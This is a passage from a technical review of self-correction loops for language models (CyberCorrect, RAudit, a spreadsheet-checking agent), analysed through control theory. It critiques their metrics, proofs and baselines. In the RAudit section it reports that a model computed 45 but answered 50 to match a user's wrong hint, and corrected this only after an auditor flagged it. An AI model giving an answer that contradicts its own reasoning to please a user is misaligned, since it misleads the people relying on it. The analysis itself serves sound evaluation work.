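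Wu and colleagues tested the system on 440 reasoning tasks that GPT-4 had generated, most of them with one deliberate error. CyberCorrect reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for CoVe, the best baseline, and 58.4% with no correction. It also beat CoVe by 3.2 points on both MATH and StrategyQA. The researchers then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Overshoot rate |
|---|---|---|
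| Full system | 79.8% | 8.2% |
| No error detector | 72.4% | 19.3% |
| Generic repair prompts | 74.2% | 14.8% |
| No stated confidence | 76.3% | 11.4% |
| No convergence rules | 76.7% | 17.5% |
| No rollback | 77.1% | 15.6% |

The detector and the specific prompts appear to matter most. The smaller differences between versions are unreliable because each accuracy figure, based on 440 tasks, has a standard error of about 2 points. For example, a simpler version that dropped stated confidence, the logic check and the third round scored 77.9%, higher than the version that dropped only stated confidence.

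The overshoot rate is also an imperfect measure of how often revisions do harm, because it is the share of tasks on which the detector's own score rose by more than 0.1. If a revision replaces a hesitant right answer with a confident wrong one, the score may fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The program then records progress, and nothing triggers a rollback. Such mistakes are possible because the score tracks human ratings of severity imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.71 on a sample of 100 tasks.

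The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many initially right answers each method made wrong. CyberCorrect fixed 68.7% of the initially wrong answers. If it started from the uncorrected accuracy of 58.4%, those fixes alone would have raised accuracy to 87.0%. It finished at 79.8%, so it must have made about 12% of the initially right answers wrong. The same calculation gives 15% to 16% for CoVe. By this estimate, CyberCorrect's rate is about a fifth lower than CoVe's, although its reported overshoot rate is 41% lower.

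The convergence rate has a similar flaw. A score that moves from 0.64 to 0.62 counts as converged, even though the detector still reports a serious error.

Wu and colleagues compare rollback to protection against integrator windup, but CyberCorrect stores no sum of errors that could wind up. Rollback restores an earlier output, which is closer to keeping the best version so far, though it doesn't always do that. A score could rise from 0.40 to 0.48 and then to 0.56 without triggering a rollback, whereas a program that kept the best version would return the first, which has the lowest score.

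The system makes 14.7 model calls per task, compared with 6.2 for CoVe, and the study does not test it against a majority vote that uses a similar number of calls. The researchers describe control theory as a "design vocabulary" and do not claim to prove stability.

### RAudit and the three-term controller

Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, borrow more of the machinery of control. Their system uses a PID controller, the standard type in industry, which combines the current error (the proportional term), the sum of past errors (integral) and the latest change in the error (derivative):

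uₜ = Kₚ·eₜ + Kᵢ·(e₀ + … + eₜ) + K_d·(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The error e is the gap between a target score of 0.8 and the score an auditor model gives the reasoning, plus a penalty if several agents reach agreement while sharing less evidence. If three rounds score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with no penalty, the errors are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With gains of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the proportional, integral and derivative terms in the last round are 0.05, 0.06 and −0.02, so their sum u is 0.09. The integral term raises u because it adds up the errors from all three rounds, while the derivative term lowers u because the score is improving.

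The auditor has no answer key and checks only whether the reasoning supports the conclusion. In one test, a user's hint suggested a wrong answer of 50. Llama 3.3 70B calculated 45 but answered 50 to match the hint. After the auditor flagged the contradiction, the model changed its answer to 45. Across 500 GSM8K problems, such hints lowered Llama's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and the audit raised it to 96.6%.

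This check fails when the reasoning is wrong but consistent. On questions about cause and effect, 51 cases resisted correction in all five models tested. The measured benefit also depended on who judged the answers. The next table shows fixes minus breaks for the same responses under two judges:

| Model | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
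| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

The weaker judge made critique look helpful for four of the five models, and the stronger one for only Llama.

Chang and Geng call the PID framework an approximation and acknowledge that language model agents are not linear time-invariant systems, meaning that their responses are neither proportional to the input nor constant over time. The integral and derivative terms also had little opportunity to affect the experiments, because runs on GSM8K averaged fewer than two rounds. No test compares the full controller with a simpler rule.

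The paper's two formal results guarantee less than they seem to. One states that the correction signal, u, stays bounded and that the intensity of the critique doesn't oscillate. The stated condition allows any weighted sum of the gains below 1/γ, where γ is the factor by which the intensity decays each round, but the proof requires the sum to be at most 1 − γ. When γ is 0.9, the stated limit is about 1.11 and the proof's limit is 0.1. The proof also adds u directly to the intensity, whereas the published algorithm uses u only to decide whether to intervene.

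The other result is that deliberation ends quickly if disagreement between agents shrinks by a constant factor on average in each round. This conclusion follows mostly from the assumption about shrinking disagreement, and agents can still agree on a wrong answer. The main experiments used a single agent, so they involved no disagreement between agents.

### Rereading the result by another path

In the loops above, a model judges text that a model wrote. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) studies a system that also recomputes the result. Dastidar is the founder and chief executive of Leni, which sells the system, and no outside group has replicated the evaluation.

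On spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 edits and saves a file. LibreOffice then recalculates every formula, and a separate program reads the values back. A small model trained for this job compares the values with the request and flags any discrepancy for Claude to repair. Recalculating can reveal a formula that looks right but gives an unexpected value.

The complete system solved 91.25% of 400 tasks, 11 points more than Claude alone. Better prompts and the surrounding software accounted for 9.5 of those points, and the checking loop accounted for only 1.5, or six tasks. The baseline came from a public leaderboard that used a three-line prompt, so the 11-point difference does not come from a controlled comparison.

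The study's most useful figures describe what the checker did on the 397 tasks where it ran:

| Checker's verdict | Result was right | Result was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 357 | 32 |
| Flagged | 0 | 8, of which 6 were repaired |

The false acceptance rate was 80%, which is poor for a check with access to recalculated values. But the checker raised no false alarms, so the loop had little opportunity to do harm. The loop's correction rate was 15% (6 out of 40). At that rate and this starting accuracy, the loop would break even with a damage rate of 1.7%. The true damage rate is unlikely to be that high, since there were no breaks in 357 cases.

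These counts may not cover everything the loop did. Dastidar also reports that the agent changed its output and entered a second round on 26 tasks, more than the eight flagged ones. The table does not show whether the other changes helped or hurt.

Dastidar estimates that better detection could add up to 8 points and better repair only 0.5. At the current repair rate of 75%, catching all 32 missed errors would add 6 points, so improving detection would still help more.

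Such improvements could matter more in long tasks. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently, the whole task succeeds 60% of the time. A loop that catches 20% of errors and repairs 75% of those, with no false alarms, would raise this to 65%, and catching 80% would raise it to 82%. Dastidar hypothesizes that the benefit grows with task length but does not test this. On GAIA, which requires many tool calls, the loop contributed only about 1 point of the final 75.2% score.

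In another test, Claude replaced the small model in comparing the spreadsheets with the request, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the small model's better result to its independence, but each version ran only once, and the small model also had special training. Testing a model from another company without that training would help separate the effect of independence from that of training.

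### What a stability guarantee would require

Better scores do not guarantee that a loop will stay near its target. *Large Language Models in the Loop* gives a template for such a guarantee in machines and networks. The guarantee holds only if the underlying loop is already stable and the language model's error has a known limit.

The word-count loop shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that a reviser adds an unwanted change of wₜ words to each correction:

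eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)·eₜ + wₜ

If k is between 0 and 2 and wₜ is never larger than W in either direction, the error eventually settles within

W / (1 − |1 − k|)

With k = 0.5 and W = 2, the text ends up within 4 words of the target. A stable loop limits the effect of each disturbance but doesn't guarantee an exact result while the disturbances continue. Control engineers call this property input-to-state stability. If k were 2.5, the errors could grow no matter how small W was. If W had no limit, one bad revision could throw the text far off target at any time. A limit that holds only with high probability gives a weaker guarantee, because a violation becomes likely over thousands of rounds.

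The survey applies this reasoning to a design in which a language model occasionally adjusts the goals or settings of a fast conventional controller. For example, the model might choose a room's target temperature while a thermostat maintains it. A bad target would make the room uncomfortable but would not make the thermostat unstable, and a filter could reject targets outside a safe range.

The survey calls its result "a design template, not a theorem". Models can be confident when they are wrong, so their output probabilities don't give a reliable limit on error. One possible approach is conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set statistical limits on error and lets a model defer a decision when it is too uncertain. The survey finds that no current method gives the uniform limit the template needs.

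The loops in this section are further from a guarantee because they have no conventional controller underneath. The model itself makes the corrections.

| Loop | Evidence used for correction | Stable underlying loop | Limit on the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | The model's own judgment | Not shown | None, only average rates for one round |
| CyberCorrect | Severity score from the same model | Not shown | None |
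| RAudit | Auditor's score and agreement between agents | Partly assumed | None |
| Leni's spreadsheet loop | Recalculated values | Not shown | None, only error rates on test tasks |

Most of these loops also have no measure of distance from the true goal to which a limit could apply. CyberCorrect and RAudit use numerical scores, but proving that such a score converges would not show that the answer is right.

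A narrower guarantee is possible wherever a sound check exists. If the program releases only outputs that pass, every released output has the checked property, whatever the model does. The survey describes a comparable safeguard in SwarmGPT, where a language model proposes positions for a group of drones and an optimization program corrects them before flight. A coding agent's program could likewise require code to pass simple checks, such as whether it compiles, but this would not guarantee that the agent ever produces code that passes.
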